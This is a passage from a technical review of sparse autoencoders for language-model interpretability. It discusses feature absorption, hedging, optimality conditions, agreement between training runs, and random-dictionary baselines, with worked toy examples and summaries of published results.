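Even if training always found the dictionary and codes with the lowest possible loss, that dictionary could differ from the true one. This is because the loss penalizes less sparse codes, and the true codes may not be the sparsest ones that fit the data.

### A parent and a child

Let a and b be perpendicular directions of length 1, say a for "dog" and b for "labrador". Each has strength 1 when active. b never occurs without a, and it occurs in 20% of the inputs that contain a. Most inputs contain neither, so the best bias is zero and those inputs add nothing to the loss. If a were active on every input, the bias could represent it without adding to the loss. The table compares two dictionaries on the inputs that contain a.

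| Dictionary | Code when a is alone (80%) | Code when both are active (20%) | Average L1 | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 on a | 1 on a, 1 on b | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| a and (a + b)/√2 | 1 on a | √2 on the merged atom | 1.08 | 1.00 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every vector exactly, but the one with the merged atom has sparser codes by either measure. An optimal SAE will therefore have a "dog" atom that fires on every dog except labradors. The encoder can compute these codes exactly in a single pass, using the rows a − b and √2·b.

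The activation vectors alone don't show whether the merged atom is a mistake, because a network with two mutually exclusive features, one along a and the other along a + b, would produce exactly the same data. This is why the uniqueness theorems require more varied codes. The merged atom is wrong only if the network computes with a and b separately, and finding that out requires looking at how the network uses them.

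### What brings the true pair back

Suppose b sometimes occurs alone. The merged dictionary can produce b exactly only by subtracting a from √2 times the merged atom, and non-negative codes rule out subtraction. Its closest approximation leaves half of b's squared length unexplained. With a weak penalty, the best pair of atoms is therefore a and b again. A stronger penalty still tilts the best second atom slightly from b towards a, by about 5 degrees if 10% of inputs contain b alone and λ is 0.1.

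Letting the strengths vary helps less than one might expect. If a second atom makes an angle φ with a, an input with strength s of a and t of b has a code with an L1 of

s + t · tan(φ/2)

as long as the input lies between the two atoms. A smaller angle is cheaper, so the best second atom points at the most b-heavy input in the data. Suppose a always has strength 1 and b varies between 0.5 and 1.5, still only alongside a. The best second atom is then 2a + 3b, scaled to length 1. It needs two active atoms on nearly every input that contains both features, just as the true pair does, so L0 no longer favours it. L1 still does. The penalty selects b itself only if b is sometimes far stronger than a.

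Adding a third atom brings the problem back, even when b can occur alone. The best three atoms are then a, b and the merged atom, and each input needs only one of them.

| Data | Atoms allowed | Best dictionary under a weak L1 penalty | Average L1 | Average L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b only with a | 2 | a, a + b | 1.08 | 1.00 |
| b alone in 10%, both in 20% | 2 | a, b | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| b only with a, strength 0.5 to 1.5 | 2 | a, 2a + 3b | 1.11 | 1.20 |
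| b alone in 10%, both in 20% | 3 | a, b, a + b | 1.08 | 1.00 |

(The columns in the table still have to be rescaled to length 1, and the averages are over inputs that contain at least one of the features.)

In a real SAE, the spare atom could go to a feature that has no atom yet. That usually reduces the loss more, because a missing feature adds its whole squared length to the error. With λ at 0.1, an atom for a combination of two perpendicular features reduces the loss more only if the combination is more than about 16 times as common as the missing feature. But if feature frequencies range over several orders of magnitude, many combinations will be that much more common than a missing feature. A wide SAE can therefore learn many combinations while it still lacks atoms for rare features.

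### Absorption and splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, trained small SAEs on nearly the same example. Their data had four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and the SAE had four atoms. With independent features, it learned all four exactly. Then they let one of the rare features fire only alongside the common one, which gives the same 20% as above. The child's column became a mixture of the two, and the parent's atom stopped firing whenever the child was present, even though the L1 coefficient was only 0.00003. They named this feature absorption. (Plascencia's SAEs never merged a parent and child, but they were nowhere near a sparse solution.)

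To look for absorption in a language model, they chose a property that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. In one Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 atoms, an atom fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own atom. The "short" atom's column has a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the "S" atom's cosine. But the "short" atom fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

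When the researchers removed the "short" atom's contribution, the model became much worse at naming the word's first letter. They then subtracted the "starts with S" direction from the atom's column and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. So the model does use a general "starts with S" direction on "short", and the SAE has put it in the wrong atom. The toy example lacked this kind of evidence.

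Chanin and colleagues counted such cases across hundreds of SAEs and found absorption in every one they tested. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, as the example suggests. It also occurred with TopK, which has no L1 penalty, presumably because merging two atoms frees a slot for something else. Their count is conservative, since they included only cases where the general atoms were completely inactive and a single other atom dominated. They also couldn't measure absorption after layer 17 in Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the spelling information to a later token.

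Adjusting L0 didn't remove the problem. At low L0, the first-letter atoms were usually right when they fired but missed many words. Raising L0 made them catch more words but also fire wrongly more often. The best compromise was an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second, but no SAE matched the linear classifier.

Feature splitting is the same trade-off when the child features cover the whole parent. If every dog in the data belongs to a breed with its own merged atom, the separate "dog" atom never fires and can represent something else. For example, one Gemma Scope SAE has separate atoms for words beginning with "l" and "L". Chanin and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because both atoms are easy to find and combine. Absorption is worse for someone who wants a detector, because the general atom looks complete until someone tests a word it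 misses, such as "short".

### Too few atoms, or too few active at once

Narrower SAEs suffer less from absorption, so one might simply train those. But consider the parent and child again with only one atom available. An atom along a leaves b unexplained on 20% of inputs, which gives an average squared error of 0.20. Tilting the atom by an angle θ towards b makes it worse for a alone but better for both together, and the average error becomes

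0.8 sin²θ + 0.2(1 − sin 2θ)

This is lowest at about 13 degrees, at 0.15. The best single atom is therefore "dog" with some "labrador" mixed in, and the share of "labrador" is 0.24 times that of "dog".

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found almost exactly this effect, which they call hedging, in one-atom SAEs trained on data with the same proportions, where the child's share was about a quarter of the parent's. A stronger L1 penalty doesn't prevent it, because the tilted atom fires on the same inputs as before. Hedging also occurs without a hierarchy. If two features tend not to occur together, the atom for one includes a negative amount of the other. With independent features, the atom was correct, but the decoder's bias absorbed the missing feature at a strength equal to its frequency.

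When features were correlated but not hierarchical, an SAE with enough atoms for every feature learned the true ones. SAEs trained on language models probably always have fewer atoms than the model has features, so this result gives little reassurance that they learn the true features.

To measure hedging in Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 atoms to a trained SAE and continued training it. As a control, they trained the original SAE for the same extra time. They then measured how much further the old columns had moved along the new ones than along random directions. If a new atom represents a feature that older atoms had been hedging, the older atoms' columns should lose some of that feature's direction. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but still above zero at 65,536, the largest size they tried. In one case study, the new atom fired on links to CSS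 style sheets in web pages. The old atom that lost most of that direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute that introduces such links among other things.

A badly chosen L0 has a similar effect even when there are enough atoms. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18 on artificial data with 11 active features on average. At 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly. At 5, every atom was wrong to some extent. An SAE that cannot use one atom for each active feature has to cover several features with one atom, and combining features that often occur together adds the least reconstruction error. At 18, some atoms were also mixtures, but many were still correct. In a smaller example, even an L0 of 1.8 instead of 2 produced visible mixing. These results suggest erring on the high side, but nobody knows the true L0 for a language model, or whether it is the same for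 all kinds of text.

### A condition that every optimal dictionary meets

Dorrell derives a general condition from the L1 objective that covers many of these cases. Take two atoms, d and j. Suppose we tilt j's column slightly towards d, by an amount ε, and reduce d's weight by ε times j's weight to compensate. The reconstruction doesn't change. The average L1 falls by

ε · (1 − cos(d, j)) · mean(z_j)

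where the cosine term accounts for the small change in the length of column j. The catch is that d's weight can't go below zero. If j ever fires while d is off, we have to raise d's weight on all inputs by a constant, and let the bias cancel it. The constant has to be ε times the largest weight that j takes while d is off. So the trade is not worth making if

1 − cos(d, j) ≤ max(z_j while d is off) / mean(z_j)

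In an optimal dictionary, this condition must hold for every pair. If d is "dog" and j is "labrador", the left-hand side is 1 and the right-hand side is zero, because a labrador never occurs without a dog. The true pair therefore violates the condition. The merged dictionary satisfies it because the merged atom fires only while the "dog" atom is off.

There is also a stricter version for all the atoms at once. For each atom d, list the numbers 1 − cos(d, j) for every j. This list must be a weighted average of the lists z_j/mean(z_j) from inputs on which d is off. (In geometric terms, it must lie in their convex hull.)

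Mutually exclusive features generally pass if they are all inactive often enough. Strict hierarchies fail unless parent and child are perfectly aligned. Dorrell describes splitting and absorption as two ways to replace a hierarchy with exclusive categories. In absorption, one of the categories is "none of the other breeds".

A similar condition for the reconstruction error gives a result much like hedging. If the dictionary contains "dog" but not "labrador", the best "dog" atom must include some of the "labrador" direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the network. Dorrell also works out that a single number gets two opposite atoms if it is above its minimum on more than half of the inputs, and one otherwise. This may explain the opposite atoms that fire very often, which others had found in SAEs for Gemma 2.

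These conditions only cover small changes to a dictionary, so a dictionary can pass them without being the best one. When b can occur alone, the pair a and b passes, yet adding a third atom still lowers the loss. Dorrell gives a separate test for added atoms, under which a new atom can lower the loss unless every input's reconstruction error has length at most λ/2 (with the penalty written as in the earlier loss). Shrinkage reduces the coefficient of each active atom in the true pair by λ/2, so an input with both features has an error of length 0.71λ, which exceeds this limit. The same is true of any input with two perpendicular atoms active.

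Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 atoms trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text it was trained on, none of 14 million pairs failed. He then applied the same SAE to data that it had not been trained for:

| Test data | Result |
|---|---|
| Web text, layer 8 | No failures |
| Layers 7 and 9 | No failures |
| Layer 6 | 22 pairs failed |
| Layer 4 | 146 pairs failed |
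| Layer 10 | 3 pairs failed |
| English Wikipedia | No failures |
| French and German Wikipedia, computer code | Some pairs failed |

Most of the failures were hierarchies that didn't exist in the training text. One atom responds to foreign words in English prose, so on French Wikipedia it fires nearly everywhere, and a grammatical atom for "as" and "like" fires only where the first atom does. On Python code, an atom for stray spaces became the parent of an atom that normally fires on islands and beaches.

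So the test can detect a dictionary that no longer suits its data, but it is lenient. The right-hand side uses a maximum, so one strong input with the child alone can be enough to pass. This means 14 million passes don't show that the SAE is close to the best solution. They are consistent with the theory, which describes an optimal dictionary, but they don't show whether the hierarchies the theory rules out exist in GPT-2. The derivation also assumes an L1 penalty and a perfect solver, so it doesn't directly apply to TopK.

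### Taking atoms apart

If wide SAEs contain many merged atoms, it should be possible to break them into parts. Leask and colleagues tested this by training a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of the first. The columns were often sparse sums of a smaller set of directions, and the parts often made sense, as they did for the "Einstein" atom.

Their other experiment moved atoms between SAEs of different sizes. Some atoms from a larger SAE improved the reconstruction when added to a smaller one, so the smaller SAE had been missing information. Others could only replace atoms already in the smaller SAE, because they represented the same information in finer detail. They base their claim that no size of SAE gives canonical units on both experiments.

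A meta-SAE is itself a sparse dictionary, so it also tends to learn merged atoms, and it will find shared parts wherever related concepts have related directions. The network could still use a column as a single unit even if the meta-SAE decomposes it neatly. The "short" atom is a clearer case because the researchers removed one part of the column and saw the model's behaviour change.

### Shapes that an encoder can isolate

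So far every true feature has been a single direction. Other arrangements run into the limits that Hindupur and colleagues found on where an atom can fire. They derive these limits by treating the activation rule as a projection, in which the encoder computes Wx + c and then replaces the result with the nearest allowed code. ReLU allows every non-negative code, and TopK allows only those with at most k active atoms.

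| Encoder | Region where an atom fires | Concepts it can isolate | Can the number of active atoms vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary separates from the rest | Yes |
| TopK | A union of pyramid-shaped regions | Those that differ from the rest in angle | No |

A ReLU atom can respond to any one of seven days placed around a circle, since a straight line can separate that day from the other six. But if the network also represented "some day or other" at the centre of the circle, no line could separate that point from all seven days, so no single ReLU atom could respond to it alone. A TopK encoder without biases picks the same atoms for a vector and for twice that vector, so it can't give "warm" and "hot" different atoms if their vectors differ only in length. These limits apply to single atoms, and a group of atoms may still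 carry the information.

### Circles and curved surfaces

Suppose a network represents the time of day as a point on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE covers the circle with seven evenly spaced atoms. If only one atom can be active, the squared error is largest halfway between two atoms, about 26 degrees from each, where it is sin²(π/7), or about 0.19. The average over the circle is about 0.06. Keeping the squared error below 0.01 everywhere on the circle takes 32 atoms. On the surface of a sphere, the same accuracy takes at least 400.

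With two atoms active at a time, four are enough to represent the whole circle, one at each end of two perpendicular axes. But adding more atoms keeps lowering the L1 penalty. The average L1 is 1.27 with four atoms, 1.07 with seven and 1.004 with thirty, and it approaches 1 without ever reaching it. This is the endless splitting that Bricken and colleagues had worried about. None of the atoms is exactly wrong, but a list of thirty times of day obscures the fact that the network has one circular variable, and the order of those times can be recovered only from the angles between the columns.

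### Structure in what the SAE leaves out

If activations were only sparse sums of directions, wider SAEs should eventually explain nearly all of them. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied the part of the activations that SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 leave unexplained. They fitted a linear map to predict the SAE's error vector from the activation vector. The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

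A missing feature would produce linearly predictable error. If a direction is perpendicular to everything else and has no atom, the error is the activation vector's component along that direction, which is a linear function of the vector. As expected, the linearly predictable part shrank as SAEs grew. In the middle layers, the non-linear remainder hardly changed with width as long as L0 stayed the same. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a curve fitted to SAEs with about 16,000 to a million atoms and extrapolated to larger widths levels off at 18.6% of the variance unexplained, of which the non-linear remainder makes up 12.2 percentage points.

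SAEs trained on the non-linear part had higher error and less interpretable atoms than SAEs trained on the linear part. Replacing the encoder with a gradient pursuit solver reduced the non-linear part only slightly, so poor codes are not its main cause.

Curved features would partly fit this picture. For the circle with seven atoms and one active, the best linear map predicts only about 6% of the variance in the error, so nearly all of it would count as non-linear. But that error falls quickly as atoms are added, roughly as one over the square of their number, and Engels and colleagues saw almost no fall. The error would fall more slowly for surfaces with many dimensions, or for a dense component that isn't made of features at all, as Gao and colleagues at OpenAI had suggested. The result is good evidence that something in the activations doesn't suit a sparse dictionary, but it doesn't show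 what that is.

### Changing what the loss rewards

Matryoshka SAEs add a loss for each reconstruction from the first few atoms alone, which is meant to prevent absorption. In the example with a and b, suppose the inner reconstruction may use only the "dog" atom. If that atom does not activate on labradors, the inner squared error on those inputs is 2 instead of 1, which adds 0.2 to the average. Absorption reduces the L1 term by only about 0.12λ, so with any ordinary penalty it no longer lowers the total loss.

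But the inner reconstruction is a very narrow SAE, and narrow SAEs hedge. In their work on hedging, Chanin and colleagues point out that hedging adds some of the child to the parent's encoder row, while absorption subtracts some. They therefore gave the inner losses adjustable weights. On artificial data with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the two effects nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five nested levels and made each level's weight about 0.75 times that of the next larger level. The resulting SAE beat both the standard Matryoshka SAE and an ordinary SAE on several benchmarks, though not on all. They also show that one weight can't always balance every family of features.

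Another approach is to use information that the loss leaves out. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* points out that an SAE for a vision model treats every patch of an image separately, so the loss penalizes a "grass" atom that misses some patches of a lawn no more than one that covers the whole lawn. The paper proposes an SAE that splits each code into a part that should agree with neighbouring patches and a part for local detail. This improved recovery of the known concepts in 288 of 300 artificial settings. On a real vision model, it gave more coherent atoms but lost some fine detail in the reconstruction. The method helps only where neighbouring patches tend to share concepts.

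Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reply that ordinary SAEs may need only more atoms, because parent features that disappear at medium widths should return at larger ones. Geometry partly supports this. Suppose every pet is a dog or a cat, the feature strengths vary freely, and two atoms may be active. Inputs with dogs fill part of the plane spanned by "pet" and "dog", and inputs with cats fill part of the plane spanned by "pet" and "cat". Rebuilding all these inputs exactly requires two atoms in each plane. Three atoms are enough only if one lies in both planes and therefore points along "pet".

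With a fourth atom, each plane can have its own pair. If the data leave a gap around the "pet" direction, because the dog and cat features are never weak enough to fill it, two tighter pairs give a lower L1 penalty and the parent disappears again. Both arrangements satisfy a cap on L0 equally well. Whether the parent returns as predicted therefore depends on how the SAE enforces sparsity, and on a width that nobody can calculate in advance for a language model.

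## Agreement between runs and comparison with random dictionaries on real models

Real activations have no known dictionary to compare with, so researchers test SAEs on them indirectly. They train a second SAE and compare the two sets of atoms, replace part of an SAE with random numbers and see whether its scores drop, or change an atom's weight and watch how the model's output changes.

| Test | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
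|---|---|---|
| Train again with another random seed | At least one run has missed the true dictionary, if there is a unique one | Both runs may have made the same mistake |
| Train at another size or on other texts | The atoms depend on those choices | The loss may favour the same mixtures everywhere |
| Fix part of the SAE at random values | If the score hardly drops, it is poor evidence that training found the right values | Training helped, but the atoms may still be wrong |
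| Change an atom's weight and run the model | The direction has little effect on the outputs tested | The model may not use the direction as a unit |

Two runs can make the same mistake. In the earlier example where every labrador is also a dog, two perfectly trained SAEs would both learn the merged atom and agree completely, even if the network had separate directions for "labrador" and "dog".

### How to score agreement

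The usual score adapts the one from the tests on artificial data to compare two runs. It is the average cosine between their atoms after one-to-one matching. Wang and colleagues take this definition from Thomas Fel and colleagues (2025), who call it stability.

Two pairs of dictionaries can have the same average match similarity even when their atoms match very differently. Suppose that in the first pair, three quarters of the atoms have a match with a cosine similarity of 0.97 and the rest have one of only 0.3. The average is about 0.80, the same as in a second pair where every atom has a match at 0.80, or about 37 degrees away. Some researchers instead report the share of atoms whose match exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, that share is 75% for the first pair and 100% for the second. At 0.9, it is 75% for the first and 0% for the second.

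Duplicate atoms also inflate the score, because if both runs have ten atoms for the same direction, all ten pairs match. Choi and colleagues saw this in CLIP, a vision model, with dictionaries of 12,288 atoms. When they trained with a solver but without their refit or their penalty on similar atoms, the average cosine between runs was 0.84, but 9,270 atoms were duplicates. With both additions, only one duplicate remained and the average cosine fell to 0.78.

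Nelson and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that even perfectly matched atoms can fire on different inputs. A full comparison therefore also scores the codes, either by correlating the weights of matched atoms or by counting the active atoms that two runs share on the same input.

### Why the reports disagree

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs differing only in the random seed learned substantially different dictionaries. The same year, Song and colleagues argued that TopK SAEs are stable by the average-cosine score, but also found that consistency varies a great deal with the configuration.

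Both can be right, because such studies use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, as Choi and colleagues point out. Nelson and colleagues found that stability depends heavily on the training procedure, and they used the same one for all their SAEs. It includes a loss that discourages dead atoms and starts the encoder as an approximate inverse of the decoder. With this procedure, a plain TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms reached an average cosine similarity of 0.81 between runs on Pythia-160M.

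Dictionary size affects agreement between runs because the extra atoms in a larger dictionary tend to be unstable. Choi and colleagues counted the atoms whose average match in two other runs was above 0.7. For most ordinary SAEs, this number grew slowly or levelled off as the dictionary grew, particularly on vision models. Where it levels off, consistent atoms make up a smaller share of a larger dictionary, even though there are no fewer of them.

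The extra atoms also tend to be rarer, so training has fewer examples to learn them from. Measured agreement depends on which atoms are compared, as the ordered SAE of Wang and colleagues shows. This SAE tries to learn its atoms from most to least common. On Gemma 2 2B, with 4,096 atoms, its leading atoms agreed better between runs than those of a Matryoshka SAE. The comparison reversed somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 atoms, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE agreed less. A study that counts every atom equally will therefore find less agreement than one that weights atoms by how often they fire.

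### Designs that agree more

Nelson and colleagues made three successive changes to the TopK SAE. They allowed signed codes (AbsTopK), then added a penalty on overlap among the atoms that respond most strongly to an input, then replaced the one-pass encoder with one that runs for five steps. The table gives their results on Pythia-160M, with 40 active atoms per input. The counts of shared atoms were calculated from their published overlap ratios.

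| Design | Average cosine between runs | Shared active atoms, own encoder | Shared active atoms, solver | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | about 23 | about 21 | 0.166 |
| Signed codes | 0.87 | about 31 | about 23 | 0.177 |
| Signed codes and penalty | 0.86 | about 28 | about 26 | 0.179 |
| Signed codes, penalty and five-step encoder | 0.80 | about 22 | about 20 | 0.148 |

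Signed codes alone gave the most consistent dictionary and the most consistent codes. As intended, the penalty made the codes found by a solver (orthogonal matching pursuit) more consistent, but it slightly reduced agreement between the SAEs themselves. On the vision model DINOv2, it also made the SAEs' own codes more consistent. The five-step encoder, which had been almost perfectly stable on artificial data, had the lowest error and the least agreement here. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to optimisation. Another possible cause is that real activations have many near-equal codes that a stronger encoder can choose between.

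In every row of the table, the solver's codes agree less than those of the one-pass or five-step encoder, although a solver should do at least as well if the atoms are sufficiently distinct. Part of the agreement between encoders may therefore come from their sharing a simple rule rather than from their codes being right.

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, show the same problem in the dictionary. Each atom must lie in the convex hull of the activation vectors, so it must be a weighted average of real data points. This gives training less freedom, and agreement between runs improves. But suppose the data contain "dog" at a and "dog" plus "labrador" at a + b, and never b alone. No weighted average of those points, or of those points and zero, lies along b. If the constraint holds strictly, all runs will agree in leaving out a separate "labrador" direction, even if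 the network uses one.

The largest comparison is by Choi and colleagues, who trained seven methods on two vision models and two language models, at three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels, with three seeds each. Their solver-based method averaged 0.84 for the dictionary and 0.78 for the codes. They report gains of 17.6% and 35.9% over the average of six SAE designs, which implies averages of about 0.71 and 0.57. Compared with the best design on each measure, the gains are 1.9% and 13.3%. The improvement in the codes is therefore more impressive, although duplicates inflate some of the SAE designs' dictionary scores.

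All four models are small, with 768-dimensional activations, and agreement still falls well short of the near-perfect recovery the method achieved on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts than the artificial data, with more uneven frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of directions at all.

In one of their examples, two methods each look stable but produce different dictionaries. On CLIP, a small dictionary from their method has an atom for golden retrievers, and one four times as large has six atoms that resemble it, for things such as fur, tails, muzzles and puppies. ReLU and TopK SAEs keep almost exactly the same retriever atom at both sizes, with cosines of 0.99 and 0.98. Neither persistence across sizes nor agreement across seeds can show whether the network's own unit is the retriever or the muzzle, because their method's narrow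 atoms agree across seeds and the SAEs' broad ones persist across sizes.

### Testing the atomic theory

The atomic theory of Peng and colleagues predicts that SAEs will agree across dictionary sizes and training texts, which is a harder test than agreement across seeds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms on two text-embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts.

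To test persistence, they checked whether each atom in the 4,096-atom SAE had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in all five larger SAEs. On the Gemini model 72.6% of atoms did, and on the Nemotron model 69.4% did. Matching atoms by when they fire instead gave 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

This is good evidence against the idea that larger SAEs only replace broad atoms with narrower ones. K-means clusters, by contrast, did become strictly smaller as their number grew. But the theory's constants are unknown, so it predicts only that "many" atoms persist, and it is unclear whether 40% would have counted against it. The persistent atoms could also be mixtures that recur because all the SAEs were trained on the same data with the same kind of objective.

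Changing the data addresses part of that objection. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 atoms on five text collections, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the atoms had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. For principal component analysis, the share was at most 15%, with a median of 1%, so similarity between the collections doesn't explain the overlap by itself. Features that were common in both collections matched more often, again as predicted.

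The prediction about hierarchies has weaker support. The evidence comes from three sets of labelled features (the first letters of a text, places and biological species), with the atom that best detected each feature tested on held-out examples. Average performance was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 atoms at every level of each hierarchy, so broad features returned at large widths. The clearest case was the prefix "a". With 512 atoms, one atom detected at least 88% of the examples in each of four groups, beginning with "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". With 2,048 atoms, the corresponding atom still detected all of the "ah" examples but only 24–39% of those in the other groups, which had atoms of their own. At the largest widths, the atom for "a" became general again.

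However, the number of active atoms also increased, from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 64 in the middle ones and 128 in the two largest, where recovery peaked. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the largest ones' sparsity setting, the dip and return disappeared. They conclude that splitting may mostly come from allowing too few active atoms. This fits the theory's requirement of appropriate sparsity, but leaves little evidence that width alone brings a lost parent back. A larger dictionary also has more candidates for the best detector of any feature, which would raise these scores somewhat even if the atoms were no better.

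All three tests used embedding models, which limits what they can show. An embedding is one vector for a whole text, and developers train the model so that similar texts get similar vectors. A layer inside a language model produces a vector for every token, which later layers use in their computations. Those vectors may contain grammar, position and partial results that an embedding doesn't need, so the 70% figure may not hold for them. An embedding model also has no layers after the embedding where we could check whether the model uses an atom.

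### Random decoders and encoders

Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE scores when training can't freely choose its atoms. They built three handicapped versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every column keeps its random starting direction while the encoder trains as usual.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, the columns can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its start.
- With a frozen encoder, every row keeps its random direction, and only the thresholds and the decoder train.

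Besides explained variance, they measured three things. Automated interpretability tests descriptions of the atoms, much as O'Neill and colleagues did, and guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing picks the one or five atoms that best separate texts with a given property from texts without it, then trains a classifier on those atoms. Causal editing takes a statement such as "Paris is in France" and replaces some of the weights for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edited model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there.

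These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 atoms, 160 of them active, on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one atom | Probing, five atoms | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder, uniformly random directions | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Frozen decoder, random directions spread like the data | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
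| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The trained SAE scored 0.90 on automated interpretability, and the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88. About 30% of the atoms still scored above 0.7 with a frozen encoder.

No single baseline comes close to the trained SAEs on every measure. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from these results that the baselines match trained SAEs, but they compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline did best on each measure. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs' lead was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-atom probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

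The probing result is the most damaging, but it mostly shows a limit of probing as a measure. Probing uses the codes, which the encoder produces, and the encoder was still trained in the frozen-decoder version. A good probing score therefore can't show that the decoder's columns are right, and neither can a good automated interpretability score. A large dictionary also raises probing scores, because among 73,728 atoms some will correlate with almost any property by chance.

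Single-atom probing is also a blunt instrument. Chanin repeated it with different seeds on one fixed SAE for the same layer of the same model, and found that two single runs need to differ by about 0.035 before the difference is reliable. The trained SAE leads the better frozen decoder by 0.03. With five atoms the required difference is only about 0.012, and there the lead is 0.05. (Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, so these thresholds are only a guide.)

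Editing does use the decoder, and the fully frozen decoders do badly at it. The score averages how well an edit changes the target and how well it leaves everything else alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. The frozen decoders score 0.55 and 0.56, barely above that, while the trained SAE scores 0.72. On layer 19 the trained SAE scores only 0.51, so its closeness to the baselines there shows only that the edits hardly worked with any of them.

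The remaining case is the soft-frozen decoder, which edits as well as the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given true direction lying within reach of any column is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions. But their calculation counts a direction as within reach only if a column could point exactly along it. A column made of 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times a true feature perpendicular to that start satisfies the limit on how far it can move, and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn a good deal about the true features, and calling it a random dictionary is misleading.

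With a stricter limit of 0.95, a column can reach a cosine of only about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to its starting direction. The editing score falls to 0.68, still well above 0.5, so the result shows that useful edits don't require accurate columns.

Comparing two runs would easily reveal that a decoder was frozen or soft-frozen. Fully frozen columns from different seeds are unrelated. Soft-frozen columns can agree only in the part of length 0.6, so their matched cosines would be around 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, plus a little for chance, which is far below the usual threshold of 0.7. Agreement between runs is therefore a useful check for a failure that probing and automated interpretability miss.

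Large SAEs may also have trouble passing this check. In one JumpReLU SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that most columns were still close to their random starts after 10% of training, when the explained variance had already reached 0.82, compared with 0.86 at the end. If many columns stay that close until training ends, runs with different seeds must give different dictionaries. This could partly explain what Paulo and Belrose saw, though columns can still turn slowly after the loss has levelled off.

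### SAEs on random networks

Another control randomises the network instead of the SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the activations of untrained transformers and found interpretable features there too.

The input to such a network is still ordinary text. Each token has its own random embedding vector, and the random layers don't erase all the information about which token it was. An SAE can therefore learn an atom that fires on "Paris", which a person or a language model will find easy to label. The atom may even be correct, in that the activations do contain a direction for that token, but the network didn't learn that direction.

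A good interpretability score on a trained model could reflect only structure in the text, and nothing the model learned in training. To attribute an atom to training, we would want it to represent something that an SAE trained on a random network misses, such as a property that depends on the meaning of a whole sentence. A random network is less useful for deciding whether an atom is a true feature, because its activations may have true features of their own.

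### Probing with a solver

If the solver-based methods find better atoms, their codes might also be better for classifying text. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* tests this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 16,384 atoms, using a classifier that sees the whole code. The average test accuracies over eight datasets and three seeds were:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Codes from dictionary learning with a solver | 95.79% |
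| Raw activation vectors | 95.62% |
| TopK SAE codes | 94.63% |

The solver beat the SAE on all eight datasets and made about a fifth fewer errors on average. Its advantage over the raw activations was much smaller, at 0.17 percentage points, and the raw activations did slightly better on two datasets (identifying programming languages and human languages). On the smaller Pythia-70M, the solver scored 92.38%, while the SAE and the raw activations both scored 92.21%.

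These results show that a solver can use a dictionary of this size on real activations without losing information that the classifier needs. They provide little evidence on whether the dictionary's atoms are true features, because a classifier with access to 16,384 weights can combine many imperfect atoms. Given the results with frozen decoders, the table should also include a random dictionary. The tests also don't cover new combinations of familiar concepts, where the paper's theory predicts that solvers will help most, because no public benchmark withholds known combinations from the training texts.

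Choi and colleagues found no such general advantage when the classifier could use only one or five atoms. On Pythia-160M with five atoms, their method scored 0.78 and TopK scored 0.80 (chance is 0.5), even though their method's dictionaries were more consistent from run to run.

### What steering shows

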